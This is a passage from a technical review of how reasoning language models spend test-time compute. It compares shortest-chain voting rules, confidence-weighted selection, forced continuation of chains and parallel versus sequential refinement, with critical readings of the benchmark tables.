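The rule was also faster. With R1-32B and five chains, short-3@5 answered 33% sooner than a vote among all five, and the time saved was similar for QwQ-32B and R1-670B with nine chains. Like the first-finish rule, this rule gets faster as *k* grows.

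The rule kept its advantage when Hassid and colleagues ran the chains one at a time, stopping each new chain once it was longer than each of the three shortest finished so far. The combined length of the chains is higher than in a parallel run because the first three must all finish before any later chain can be stopped early.

On 90 problems, a 4-point lead is fewer than four problems, and a 2-point lead fewer than two. The lead's appearance in six models is more persuasive than its size, although all six answered the same problems. Having more chains probably explains little of the gain for R1-670B. By a normal-curve estimate, 100,000 tokens allow about five chains under a plain vote and between five and six under short-3@*k*. Most of the improvement must then come from keeping the longest chains out of the vote, which fits the finding that the longest chain did worse than a random one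 in every test.

The choice of *m* seems to matter little once it reaches 3. Hassid and colleagues compared values of 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. At small budgets, *m* = 1 was best. At larger budgets, the other values performed about equally, with a slight advantage for the higher ones. They also tested tie-breaking, where favoring the shortest chain worked better than choosing at random, and favoring the longest was worst. Both tests used only LN-Super-49B, which gained the most from short chains among the four main models. A larger *m* may be safer for models that gain less from them.

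A later paper, *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026), reported less favorable results for Short@n, a rule that favors the shortest chains and stops early. Short@n used modestly less compute than a plain vote and was consistently less accurate. The matching rule for the longest chains was even less accurate and saved no compute. The paper proposes Think@n, which favors chains with many tokens on which the model's prediction is still changing in its later layers. Think@n matched or beat the plain vote's accuracy with about half the compute.

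The conflict with the results of Hassid and colleagues may come from differences in the models or in the number of chains, because a vote among all chains tends to gain more from additional chains than a vote among a fixed number of them. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning models, also found a plain vote generally best on AIME 2024, but compared it only with choosing the single shortest chain. The evidence for short-3@*k* is therefore good on one set of mathematics problems with up to ten chains, and much weaker beyond that.

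### Scoring answers by their average length

Zeng and colleagues keep every chain in the vote. Their Shortest Majority Vote groups the chains by answer and gives each answer the score

$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{\log l_i}$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the number of chains that reached answer *i* and *l<sub>i</sub>* is their average length. The answer with the highest score wins. Since every chain has to finish, the rule costs as much as a plain majority vote and takes just as long.

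The logarithm makes the length term very weak. An answer with *c*<sub>1</sub> votes and average length *l*<sub>1</sub> loses to an answer with *c*<sub>2</sub> votes only if the second answer's average length is below

$$l_1^{\,c_2/c_1}$$

Suppose one answer has five votes and its chains average 16,000 tokens. An answer with four votes wins only if its chains average under about 2,300 tokens, since 16,000 to the power 0.8 is 2,308. An answer with one vote would need a chain of fewer than 127 tokens to beat an answer with two votes whose chains average 16,000 tokens.

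With 16 chains, the closest vote that is not a tie is eight to seven. If the leading answer's chains average 16,000 tokens, the other answer wins only if its chains average less than about 4,800, under a third as long. In the five-chain samples that Zeng and colleagues measured, even the longest chain was on average only about twice as long as the shortest, so the score mainly breaks ties.

In the eight-chain example, A and B have two votes each, with average lengths of 12,500 and 6,500 tokens, while C has four votes and averages 13,500. Dividing each vote count by the natural logarithm of average length gives scores of 0.212 for A, 0.228 for B and 0.421 for C. Length moves B ahead of A, but C still wins by a wide margin. Dividing by average length instead of its logarithm would make B the winner by a small margin. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, but the unit of length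 can. Counting characters instead of tokens would further reduce the effect of length.

The results fit this description. With two chains, every disagreement is a tie, so the rule amounts to taking the shortest chain, which on AIME beat a plain vote by 1.6 to 4.2 points for every model but the early QwQ. With 16 chains, where ties are rarer, the differences were mostly smaller:

| Model | AIME: plain vote | AIME: Shortest Majority Vote | GPQA: plain vote | GPQA: Shortest Majority Vote |
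|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32b | 72.9 | 73.8 | 63.3 | 63.5 |
| R1-Distill-14b | 71.8 | 71.6 | 56.2 | 56.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5b | 40.0 | 42.2 | 29.6 | 30.2 |
| QwQ (early version) | 51.3 | 50.9 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| LIMO | 68.9 | 70.0 | 55.6 | 55.9 |

Averaged over the five models, the gain was 0.7 points on AIME and 0.3 on GPQA Diamond. Zeng and colleagues describe their method as substantially better than ordinary voting, but the largest gain in the table, for R1-Distill-1.5b, is two problems out of 90. The rule is still worth using where all the chains have to finish anyway, because it requires no extra sampling and ties have to be broken somehow. A developer should first check that the model's shorter chains are at least as accurate as its longer ones.

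Althoubi ran a much broader test of weighted votes in September 2026. It compared seven methods with a plain vote among eight chains, using eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 combinations. Six methods weighted each vote by one signal, such as chain length, token probability or agreement with the other chains. The seventh used a selector fitted to all six signals. The length method gave shorter chains larger weights, but the paper does not give the formula, so it is unclear how quickly a vote's weight fell as the chain grew.

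None of the 280 combinations significantly beat the plain vote after correcting for the number of tests. Five did before the correction, but chance alone would produce about 14. This isn't strong evidence against weighting, because the weights rarely changed the decision. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of 65,576 decisions, so they disagreed about 1,000 times, or fewer than four times per combination on average. Even four wins out of four would not pass a two-sided sign test at the 5% level.

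Where the two votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the rest of those cases, the net gain over all decisions was about 0.2 percentage points. Weighting probably did no harm, but the benefit was too small to matter. With reasoning on, the two Qwen3 models got more than half of their chains wrong on an average of only 13.6% of problems. On the remaining problems, the plain vote was nearly always right already.

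These results don't extend to short-*m*@*k*, because Althoubi tested only weights and explicitly left out methods that discard chains. In the eight-chain example, a mild weight leaves C ahead with twice as many votes as any other answer, whereas short-3@8 stops before any chain has reached C. Discarding chains has a larger effect than weighting them, for better or worse, so it can do more harm when a model's length signal is misleading.

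### Length and token confidence

Many recent selection methods use the model's token probabilities instead of length. One that often serves as a baseline is DeepConf, short for Deep Think with Confidence. As *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* describes it, DeepConf starts from the log-probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each position and combines them into a confidence score for the chain. One version of the score uses only the last part of the chain, and another takes the lowest average over any window of a fixed size. If chain *i* has score *s<sub>i</sub>*, the vote returns

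$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i s_i \, \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

A filtered version first keeps only the most confident chains, such as the top 10%. DeepConf can also save tokens by stopping some chains early. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it finishes some chains first, uses them to set a confidence threshold, and may then stop a later chain when its average confidence over a recent window falls below that threshold.

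The lowest-window score depends on length even if short and long chains are equally confident. A chain of 4,000 tokens has about two separate windows of 2,048 tokens, while one of 20,000 has nearly ten, and the lowest of ten random values tends to be lower than the lowest of two. Keeping chains with a high lowest-window score therefore tends to keep short ones.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* found that, within a problem, the rank correlation between chain length and the lowest-window score was −0.53 on MATH-500 and −0.75 on GSM8K. Among correct MATH-500 chains, length had a correlation of −0.50 with the lowest-window score but only −0.08 with average confidence, so taking the minimum created most of the dependence on length. After controlling for length, the lowest-window score predicted correctness no better than chance. On GSM8K, where most chains are shorter than one window,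 length alone predicted correctness better than average confidence did (0.636 against 0.595).

Other measures of confidence seem to add something to length. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) proposes a method called CDG, which follows how confidence changes over the course of a chain. To check that it was not just detecting length, the study drew 512 chains per question, split them into the 256 shortest and the 256 longest, and ran CDG on each half. Averaged over the benchmarks, CDG beat a plain vote in both:

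| Model | Gain among the shortest 256 | Gain among the longest 256 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

The check is only partial, because lengths still vary a good deal within each half. CDG's extra signal also requires token probabilities, which some providers don't supply, and the test used far more chains than would be practical for most applications.

Weighting votes and discarding chains have different effects when based on confidence, as they do when based on length. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared several DeepConf-style votes over 128 chains per question. The results differed only marginally from those of a plain vote, except when the filter kept just the top 10% of chains. That left about 13 chains to vote, compared with about 51 in the original DeepConf tests, where the filter performed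 better. A strict filter or a small *m* can make a vote worse simply by leaving too few chains.

No one has yet directly compared length and confidence on a large public set of chains. Hariri and colleagues released 1.4 million sampled attempts in August 2026, but their main comparison of selection rules includes none based directly on length. It does include an indirect test using two other rules. One picks the chain with the highest sum of token log-probabilities, which favors short chains because each log-probability is zero or negative, so every extra token tends to lower the sum. The other picks the chain with the highest average log-probability, which removes the direct penalty on length.

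With 80 chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 on each of 120 competition problems, the sum gave 77.5% accuracy and the average only 65.8%. A single chain scored 75.6% and a plain vote 78.3%. The gap between sum and average suggests that much of the sum's advantage came from length, though the chain with the highest sum need not be the shortest. Anyone can test short-*m*@*k* directly on the released data without running a model. The data include 80 chains for each of these 120 problems and for 186 others, mostly from newer contests.

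### Choosing m and k

The right values depend on the token budget and the acceptable wait. The table gives estimates of token use and wait for R1-Distill-Qwen, assuming that the chain lengths for a question follow a normal distribution with a mean of 11,400 tokens and a standard deviation of about 3,800. Each cell lists total tokens, then sequential tokens, in thousands.

| Chains started | First to finish | *m* = 3 | *m* = 5 | Full vote |
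|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 / 6.9 | 51 / 11.4 | 57 / 15.9 | 57 / 15.9 |
| 8 | 48 / 5.9 | 72 / 9.6 | 82 / 12.0 | 91 / 16.9 |
| 16 | 74 / 4.6 | 117 / 7.6 | 138 / 9.2 | 182 / 18.2 |

With five chains, the estimated wait for *m* = 3 is 28% shorter than for a full vote. Hassid and colleagues measured a 33% reduction for the same model, so the table is close enough for planning. Estimates for another model require its own mean and spread, which can be found by sampling several chains for each of a few dozen questions.

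A budget of about 50,000 tokens is enough to take the answer from the first of eight chains to finish, with a wait of 5,900 tokens, or to run short-3@5, with a wait of 11,400. About 90,000 tokens is enough for a full vote among eight chains, with a wait of roughly 16,900 tokens, short-5@9, with a wait of 11,400, or short-3@11, with a wait of 8,600. The shorter wait is usually a better reason to use the rule than the savings in total tokens, which are modest unless *k* is large compared with *m*. By the time the *m*-th chain finishes, the cancelled chains have already used most of the tokens they would have needed.

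If a model's short chains do well in a ranking test, *m* = 3 with five to ten chains is a sensible starting point. If the wait matters most, raising *k* shortens it further, but each added chain uses several thousand tokens. If accuracy falls only among the longest chains, a larger *m* makes more sense. For example, letting the shortest six of eight chains vote excludes only the two longest. When programs can't compare the answers, as with essays, only *m* = 1 will work.

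Stored chains are enough to test these choices. With *n* chains for a question, numbered from shortest to longest, the chance that chains *h*, *i* and *j* (in that order) are the three shortest in a random selection of *k* is

$$\binom{n-j}{k-3} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Applying the vote to every set of three and weighting the results by this chance gives the expected accuracy of short-3@*k*. For *n* = 20 and *k* = 8, that means checking 1,140 sets of three instead of 125,970 sets of eight. This makes it easy to try dozens of pairs of *m* and *k*, but on 30 problems the best pair will rank first partly by luck. Hariri and colleagues advise fixing such settings on separate data, so *m* and *k* should be chosen on different questions from those used to report the rule's accuracy.

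## Spending a fixed budget on one long chain or on several shorter ones

A user with a fixed token budget can sample several reasoning chains or make one chain longer. With the reasoning models of early 2025, sampling several chains usually worked better than forcing one chain past the point where it would have stopped. But several chains work worse than one long chain if each is too short to finish the problem. Much of the disagreement between published results comes from treating these two comparisons as the same.

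### What 60,000 tokens buy

QwQ-32B averaged about 15,000 tokens per chain on the questions that Agarwal and colleagues used. The table shows three ways to spend 60,000 tokens on such a model. The figures for the race are normal-curve estimates. A sixth chain would put the race slightly over budget.

| Use of the budget | Chains | Total tokens | Sequential tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, forced to continue | 1 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
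| Majority vote | 4 | 60,000 | 19,000 |
| First to finish | 5 | 55,000 | 11,000 |

For a 32-billion-parameter model like the one in the earlier example, the forced chain takes about 40% more computation than four chains of 15,000 tokens each. It may also exceed the maximum length that the model or its settings allow. Agarwal and colleagues limited each chain to 32,000 tokens on the AIME problems.

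A chain can reach 30,000 tokens because the model needed that many before writing its end-of-thinking marker, or because the model wrote the marker after 10,000 tokens and a program replaced it with "Wait", making the model continue. A high token limit lets the model finish its work in the first case, but in the second the model has already settled on an answer, which the extra tokens can only confirm or change.

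Raising the limit adds no tokens to chains that would have ended earlier, whereas forcing adds tokens to every chain, including those that are already right. So evidence that models do better with a higher limit is not evidence that forcing helps.

### Forcing a chain past its natural end

Zeng and colleagues made five models continue their finished chains on AIME problems for 40 more steps. At each step they removed the stated final answer and added "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever was more probable under the model. The early QwQ and R1-Distill-1.5b lost accuracy steadily. R1-Distill-14b, R1-Distill-32b and LIMO improved at first, mainly on their shorter chains, and then fluctuated. For these three, the share of successful corrections stopped growing after about ten steps.

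All five models corrected fewer than 10% of their wrong answers. R1-Distill-32b kept its original wrong answer 72% of the time, but QwQ did only 32% of the time, so it seems to have mostly switched from one wrong answer to another. QwQ and R1-Distill-1.5b also changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones.

Simple arithmetic shows when forcing pays. Suppose a model is right with probability *p* before the extra thinking. Forcing then corrects a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of its right ones. The change in accuracy is

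$$(1-p)\,r - p\,b$$

which is positive only if *r*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). A model that is right 70% of the time must correct wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If it corrects 10% and spoils 5%, it loses half a point. With the same rates, a model that is right 30% of the time gains 5.5 points. Forcing should therefore suit questions that the model usually gets wrong, provided it can recognize its mistakes. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the weaker models lost accuracy despite having more wrong answers to correct, because their revisions were worse.

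Zeng and colleagues also compared the coverage of ten parallel chains and 40 revisions, counting a problem as covered if at least one revision was correct. For the same number of tokens, parallel sampling raised coverage much more for both R1-Distill-32b and QwQ. One would expect this if a revision tends to follow the text it starts from, which already argues for the old answer, while a fresh chain can start differently.

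Coverage doesn't measure how well a method chooses its final answer, so the researchers also compared accuracy, using the last revision for the long chain and a majority vote for the shorter ones. Revision did better at small budgets, because a second chain adds nothing to a majority vote. Revision improved R1-Distill-32b's accuracy up to about 10,000 tokens. Further revision didn't help, but the vote could still improve with more chains.

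Agarwal and colleagues report that budget forcing lowered R1-Distill-Qwen's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 68.3% to 60.0% but raised QwQ-32B's from 79.2% to 86.7%. Each change amounts to only two or three problems out of 30. The next table shows scores averaged over all 60 of their AIME problems, with token counts in thousands.

| Model | Method | AIME | GPQA Diamond | Total tokens | Sequential tokens |
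|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | single chain | 58.8 | 60.7 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| | budget forcing | 57.6 | 58.6 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| | first of four | 66.6 | 62.6 | 31.3 | 7.8 |
| | vote among four | 67.3 | 62.1 | 45.8 | 15.7 |
| QwQ-32B | single chain | 71.9 | – | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| | budget forcing | 76.2 | 60.1 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| | first of four | 75.1 | 65.2 | 47.2 | 11.8 |
| | vote among four | 79.7 | 64.7 | 59.7 | 18.8 |

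Forcing a longer chain more than doubled R1-Distill-Qwen's token use and slightly lowered its accuracy. QwQ-32B gained about 4 points on AIME while using 59% more tokens. Its forced chain then matched the accuracy of taking the first of four chains to finish, and used half the total tokens but took twice as long. On GPQA Diamond, the forced chain scored 5 points lower than the first of four. These comparisons are rough even after averaging. The forced scores on the second 2025 AIME exam, 57.1% and 71.4%, correspond to 8 and 10 problems out of 14, so the test probably omitted one of the exam's 15 problems.

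The token budgets also differ, which makes the two parallel methods look somewhat better than they would with equal budgets. For R1-Distill-Qwen, a race among three chains would use about 25,000 tokens by the normal-curve estimate, nearly the same as forcing. Agarwal and colleagues did plot accuracy against total tokens, averaged over both models on AIME 2024 and the first AIME 2025 exam. Forcing leveled off near the 32,000-token limit, and its last point dipped because chains that hit the limit usually gave no answer.

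### More thinking and more varied answers

In smaller models, accuracy rises and then falls more clearly as chains get longer. *Does Thinking More always Help?* reports tests of three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on R1's output. On GSM8K, the smallest scored 82.2% with an average of 385 thinking tokens. Adding "Wait" to its reasoning raised its score to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but the score fell to 70.3% by about 16,000. On MATH-500, the same model gained 1.5 points as its chains grew from about 2,700 tokens to 5,000. At 16,000 tokens it scored 78.3%, below the 83.2% it scored without being forced to think longer.

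The paper's alternative is to divide the tokens among independent chains and take a majority vote. On GSM8K with 16,000 tokens, voting scored 10.1 points higher than an ordinary single chain, while forcing scored 11.8 points lower. This budget is extreme for GSM8K, where a chain usually takes 385 tokens. It allows about 41 votes, or one forced chain more than 40 times the usual length. It allows far fewer votes on AIME, where one chain can use much of the budget.

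The paper attributes the rise and fall to variance. Its model treats answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a normal curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve with spread *σ<sub>r</sub>*, whose center lies a distance *d* away. Writing *s*² for *σ*² + *σ<sub>r</sub>*², the expected reward is

$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

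The expected reward is highest when *s* equals *d*, or *σ*² equals *d*² − *σ<sub>r</sub>*². With *d* = 3 and *σ<sub>r</sub>* = 1, widening the spread of answers from 1 to 2.8 multiplies the expected reward by 2.7, because more answers land near the target. Widening it further to 10 cuts the reward by more than half, because most answers now land far away. If *d* is smaller than *σ<sub>r</sub>*, the model's typical answer is already good, and any extra variance lowers the expected reward.

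This shows that variance could produce the pattern, but answers to mathematics problems aren't arranged along a line with near misses next to the right answer. The paper also calls the early gains an illusion, which seems too strong, because a model that gives the right answer more often is more accurate, whatever the reason.

The direct evidence is entropy, which is higher when outputs vary more. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 3.0 as the smallest model's chains grew to 16,000 tokens. The measure probably included differences in wording, because final answers alone can't account for an entropy of 3.0. With 78% of answers still right, that would require more than a thousand different wrong answers per question, even if the unit is bits. Forcing clearly lowered accuracy in these small models, but the reason is less certain.

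*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra thinking that only wastes tokens from extra thinking that lowers accuracy. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, forcing R1-Distill-32b to keep thinking past its early gains mostly wasted tokens, while forcing the early QwQ to think longer lowered its accuracy.

### Problems that short chains cannot solve

The best theoretical case for a long chain comes from *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025), which studies questions about which points in a network are connected. Its simplest network has two separate paths of *L* points each. The model gets a shuffled list of links with random labels, a starting point at the end of one path, and two other endpoints. It has to find which of the two endpoints is on the same path as the start.

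Mirtaheri and colleagues analyze a simplified solver that learns about the network only by looking up the neighbors of one point at a time. Following the path from the start takes at most *L* − 1 lookups and always gives the right answer. A solver that makes (*L* − 2)/2 lookups or fewer is right exactly half the time, however it chooses them, because it always misses some link that matters. Taking a majority vote over many such answers therefore doesn't improve accuracy.

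That result covers chains too short to trace the connection. A second construction, the bridge graph, shows that short chains can fail even when they are long enough to follow the shortest route. The graph consists of *d* junctions in a row. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one of *l* steps and one of 2*l*, and they look identical until the solver has followed one for *l* steps. The solver starts at the beginning of one of two separate copies of this graph and has to say which of the two far ends it can reach. The shortest route has *ld* steps.

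For any *δ* between 0 and 1, they prove two things about a solver that explores outward from the start. With (1 + *δ*)2*ld* lookups, there is a method that succeeds with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-d\delta^2/2}$$

With no more than (1 − *δ*)(3/2)*ld* lookups, every method succeeds with probability at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + e^{-3d\delta^2/4}$$

As *d* grows, the long chain becomes almost certain to succeed, while the short one becomes almost a pure guess. For a vote among short chains to be right two thirds of the time, the number of chains has to grow exponentially with *d*.

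The reason is that the solver has at best an even chance of picking the short route at each junction, so it needs about 1.5*l* lookups per junction on average. A chain with a smaller allowance finishes only if the solver guesses unusually well. Suppose the allowance is 1.25*ld*, a quarter more than the shortest route. With 20 junctions, the solver can take five wrong turns and still finish, and its chance of taking no more than five is about 2%. With 100 junctions, it can take 25, but its chance of staying within that limit is about 3 in 10 million.

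Chains that run out of lookups can only guess, and their votes far outnumber the informed ones. To be right two thirds of the time, a vote would need about 430 chains for 20 junctions and more than two trillion for 100. A program that could recognize a complete path would need only one successful chain, so about 20 chains would be enough for 20 junctions and 1.4 million for 100. By the first formula, a single chain allowed twice as many lookups is right at least 95% of the time with 100 junctions.

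This exponential gap holds for the simplified solver. Mirtaheri and colleagues give reasons for thinking that language models face similar limits but have not proved it. They prove a weaker result for transformers, the type of network behind these models, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. One chain can solve all such connection problems if its length can grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, but chains of a fixed length can't, even if the number of chains voting grows in the same way.

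Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained small transformers on bridge graphs, some on records of a full search and others only on shortest paths. On the deepest graph, the models trained on full searches always found a valid path, while those trained on shortest paths never did. They also tested three models with 32 billion parameters, including R1-Distill-Qwen, on 32 versions of a small bridge graph. They made each chain run to 4,096 tokens, cut it off at regular intervals and asked for an answer at each cut. Accuracy stayed near chance until chains reached about 1,000 tokens, partly because the models used many of those tokens to describe their approach. Voting among up to 64 chains helped only beyond that length.

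R1-Distill-Qwen is also one of the models whose shorter AIME chains tend to be more accurate. The two findings are compatible because the short chains in the graph experiment were unfinished. On a bridge graph, a solver that continues until it reaches one of the two far ends is always right. The first of several such solvers to finish is the one that guessed best at the junctions, so taking its answer would save time without reducing accuracy. The theorem is a reason to avoid tight token limits, but it doesn't establish which of several finished chains to trust.

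### Refinement with equal token limits

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report the strongest results for sequential lengthening on ordinary benchmarks. They tested five open models with three, six or nine independent chains, and with the same numbers of successive steps. At each step after the first, they prompted the model to review its earlier reasoning and look for errors. In both versions, they chose the final answer by a vote over the answers from the chains or steps.

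The sequential version scored higher than the parallel one in 43 of 45 combinations of model, question set and number of chains, tied in one and scored lower in one. Its largest lead was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential steps and 30.0% with six parallel chains.

The two versions had equal token limits but may not have used equal numbers of tokens. Each parallel chain and each sequential step could use up to 4,096 tokens, so six of either had a limit of 24,576. But a model that runs out of space in one step can continue in the next, while a parallel chain that runs out is lost. R1-Distill-Qwen's chains averaged 11,400 tokens on Agarwal and colleagues' questions, so 4,096 can be very little for an AIME problem. The experiment may therefore have compared one chain that had enough tokens to finish with six that didn't.

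Some of the results fit this explanation. The sequential version led by an average of 18.6 points on the two AIME sets but only 4.5 on GPQA Diamond, where chains are usually shorter. Qwen3-235B's parallel score on AIME 2024 also fell from 43.3% with three chains to 40.0% with nine, which would make sense if most of its chains never reached an answer.

However, the paper's figures for accuracy per thousand tokens imply that three chains used only about 2,500 tokens in total, well under the limit. If so, cut-off chains can't explain the gap, though that would be remarkably little text for AIME problems. In another test, Sharma and Chopra gave Qwen3-30B budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond and forced it to use the full amount. The sequential version led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget. This is better evidence for refinement, because the lead persisted at the larger budgets.

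The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the reported scores are inconsistent. In the main results, GPT-OSS-120B scores 66.7% on AIME 2024 with six steps. In a separate table of seven voting methods for the same setting, the best score is 56.7%, equal to the score for six parallel chains. The lead also varied between models, averaging 32 points on AIME for the two Qwen models and 8 for the two GPT-OSS models.

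Even if the whole advantage is real, the sequential method takes much longer. Six steps take up to 24,576 sequential tokens, compared with 4,096 for six parallel chains. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge this limitation.

### Combining parallel chains with refinement

The two approaches can also be combined. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that the best mix depended on the question's difficulty. Hariri and colleagues cite that work as evidence that adjusting the budget to difficulty can work better than sampling a fixed number of chains. They also describe methods that score unfinished chains, extend the promising ones and drop the rest. These methods can recover from a bad start without relying on a chain to correct itself, but they need a reliable way to judge unfinished chains.

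In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler mixture with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each round, the model writes five solutions and then picks the best. The prompt for the next round contains the problem, the chosen solution and one of the others, picked at random as a bad example. After three rounds, the method returns the last solution chosen.

They compared this with 15 parallel solutions and with repeated revision of a single solution, on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts checked the full reasoning as well as the answer. The published averages are slightly misleading because problem 2 asks for a proof and has no final answer to vote on. The table leaves it out for every method and covers five attempts at each of the other five problems.

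| Method | Correct attempts out of 25 |
|---|---|
| One solution | 8 |
| Vote among 15 parallel solutions | 12 |
| Successive revisions | 14 |
| Three rounds of five | 16 |
| Three rounds of five, with a person choosing | 18 |

The mixture did best among the automatic methods, but only by two attempts. On a set of physics olympiad problems, it beat the parallel vote by one attempt out of 30. It is clearly faster than revising one solution 15 times. Ignoring the time spent choosing, its three rounds take as long as writing three solutions in a row instead of 15.

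The settings may have put parallel sampling at a disadvantage. Yu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated solutions much more alike. In the earlier example of two tokens at 90% and 10%, that temperature reduces the chance of drawing the less likely one to about 1 in 3.5 billion. Voting depends on chains making different mistakes, so it helps less when they are nearly identical. Refinement depends less on random variation because it changes the prompt in every round.

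In a test on three of the olympiad problems, five solutions per round worked better than two, but eight worked worse than five. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model struggled to pick the best of eight.

The same weakness appeared in programming problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 15 parallel programs, the total score was 93 when the model chose and 185 when the choice was based on the programs' actual test scores. With three rounds of five, the score was 172 when the model chose and 222 when a person chose. Refinement recovered most of what the model lost by choosing badly among finished programs, so the case for mixing is stronger in programming than in mathematics.

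*On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) also treats the two approaches as complementary. It adds that parallel sampling has its own form of waste, which arises across the questions a system answers and is more than a parallel version of overthinking.

### Deciding between one chain and several

It is safer to set each chain's token limit first, based on how many tokens the problem needs, and then work out how many chains the budget allows. When each step depends on the result of the one before, as in tracing a path through a network, extra chains can't make up for a limit that stops all of them early. If a problem takes about 25,000 tokens, a budget of 60,000 allows two complete chains. Dividing the same budget into four chains of 15,000 would probably produce no answer.

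Extending a chain is much harder to justify once it has ended by itself. Tests of forced continuation suggest that the model will usually keep its answer or do little better by changing it. A fresh chain is usually a better use of the next 10,000 tokens, especially for a model that tends to keep its wrong answers. Continuing makes more sense when a chain hit the token limit, because the model may be able to complete a sound solution.

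Revising one long chain can be the better choice when the model can correct itself or gets reliable feedback. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research in which revision beat choosing among several samples when the feedback on each attempt was more than 90% accurate. A program's tests can sometimes provide feedback that accurate, but prompting the model with only "Wait" provides none. To check a particular model, a developer can force each finished chain to continue once on a few hundred questions and count how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong. The developer should then compare the result with parallel sampling at the same average number of tokens, because an extra chain might have improved accuracy more than the revision did.

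The choice also depends on whether the user is short of tokens or short of time. If several chains can run at once, lengthening a single chain is the slowest way to use a token budget. QwQ-32B's forced chains took twice as many sequential tokens as its first-finish race, for about the same AIME accuracy. But they used half as many total tokens, which could make forcing the better choice for an overnight job. On hardware that can run only one chain at a time, parallel sampling has no speed advantage, so only accuracy per token matters.

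## Models and questions for which longer chains do better

Some models give worse answers in their shorter chains, at least on hard questions. The clearest case is Qwen3-32B, from which Agarwal and colleagues sampled eight chains for each 2024 AIME problem. The first chain to finish was right on 40% of the problems, while a majority vote among all eight was right on 90%. The advantage of short chains is also smaller on hard multiple-choice questions, and there is little evidence for it on programming and agent tasks.

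### Short-horizon and long-horizon models

The Qwen3 result comes from *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute*, published in December 2025, seven months after *First Finish Search*. Agarwal and colleagues tested six reasoning models and two models without reasoning training on GPQA Diamond and 60 AIME problems. They rated each question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all the models and split the questions at the median into easy and hard. They counted a chain as long if it exceeded the model's median length over all the questions. To limit the effect of difficulty, they used only questions for which a model had written both short and long chains. The table shows the share of chains that were correct.

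| Model | Assigned type | Easy: short | Easy: long | Hard: short | Hard: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | short-horizon | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| DAPO-32B | short-horizon | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| QwQ-32B | short-horizon | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | long-horizon | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | long-horizon | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| R1-32B | long-horizon | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
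| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | no reasoning training | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | no reasoning training | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

On easy questions, short chains did better for every model. On hard questions, short chains are still supposed to be better for short-horizon models, because these models can't keep a long argument coherent. Long-horizon models can, so their longer chains do better on problems that need more work. The paper attributes the short-horizon type to GRPO's length bias and the long-horizon type to training methods that stay stable over long texts.

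The results only weakly support the division into short-horizon and long-horizon models. QwQ-32B and DAPO-32B are classed as short-horizon even though they show no difference between short and long chains on hard questions. R1-32B is classed as long-horizon because of a one-point difference, and only Qwen3-32B has a large gap in favor of long chains. R1-32B also fits the proposed cause poorly, since it was trained to imitate R1, a GRPO model that the paper classes as short-horizon.

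Setting one length cut-off for all questions can also make short chains look more accurate when length makes no difference. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on the easier of two hard questions and 20% of the time on the other, regardless of chain length. It writes seven short chains and one long one for the easier question, and one short chain and seven long ones for the other. Both questions have short and long chains, so both pass the filter. Pooled across the two questions, the short chains are right 72.5% of the time and the long ones 27.5%. This bias weakens the results for R1 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, but it can't explain why Qwen3-32B's long chains did better.

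### The first chain against the longest

The same paper also reports how often the first of eight chains to finish was right, and how often the longest completed one was. This is a better test because each question contributes one chain to each figure, so differences in difficulty between questions can't distort the comparison. The table gives the number of AIME problems solved out of 60 and the percentage correct on GPQA Diamond.

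| Model | AIME: first | AIME: longest | AIME: vote | GPQA: first | GPQA: longest | GPQA: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 47 | 36 | 49 | 73.7 | 71.7 | 74.2 |
| DAPO-32B | 27 | 25 | 30 | 55.1 | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 45 | 41 | 49 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46 | 48 | 49 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 72.2 |
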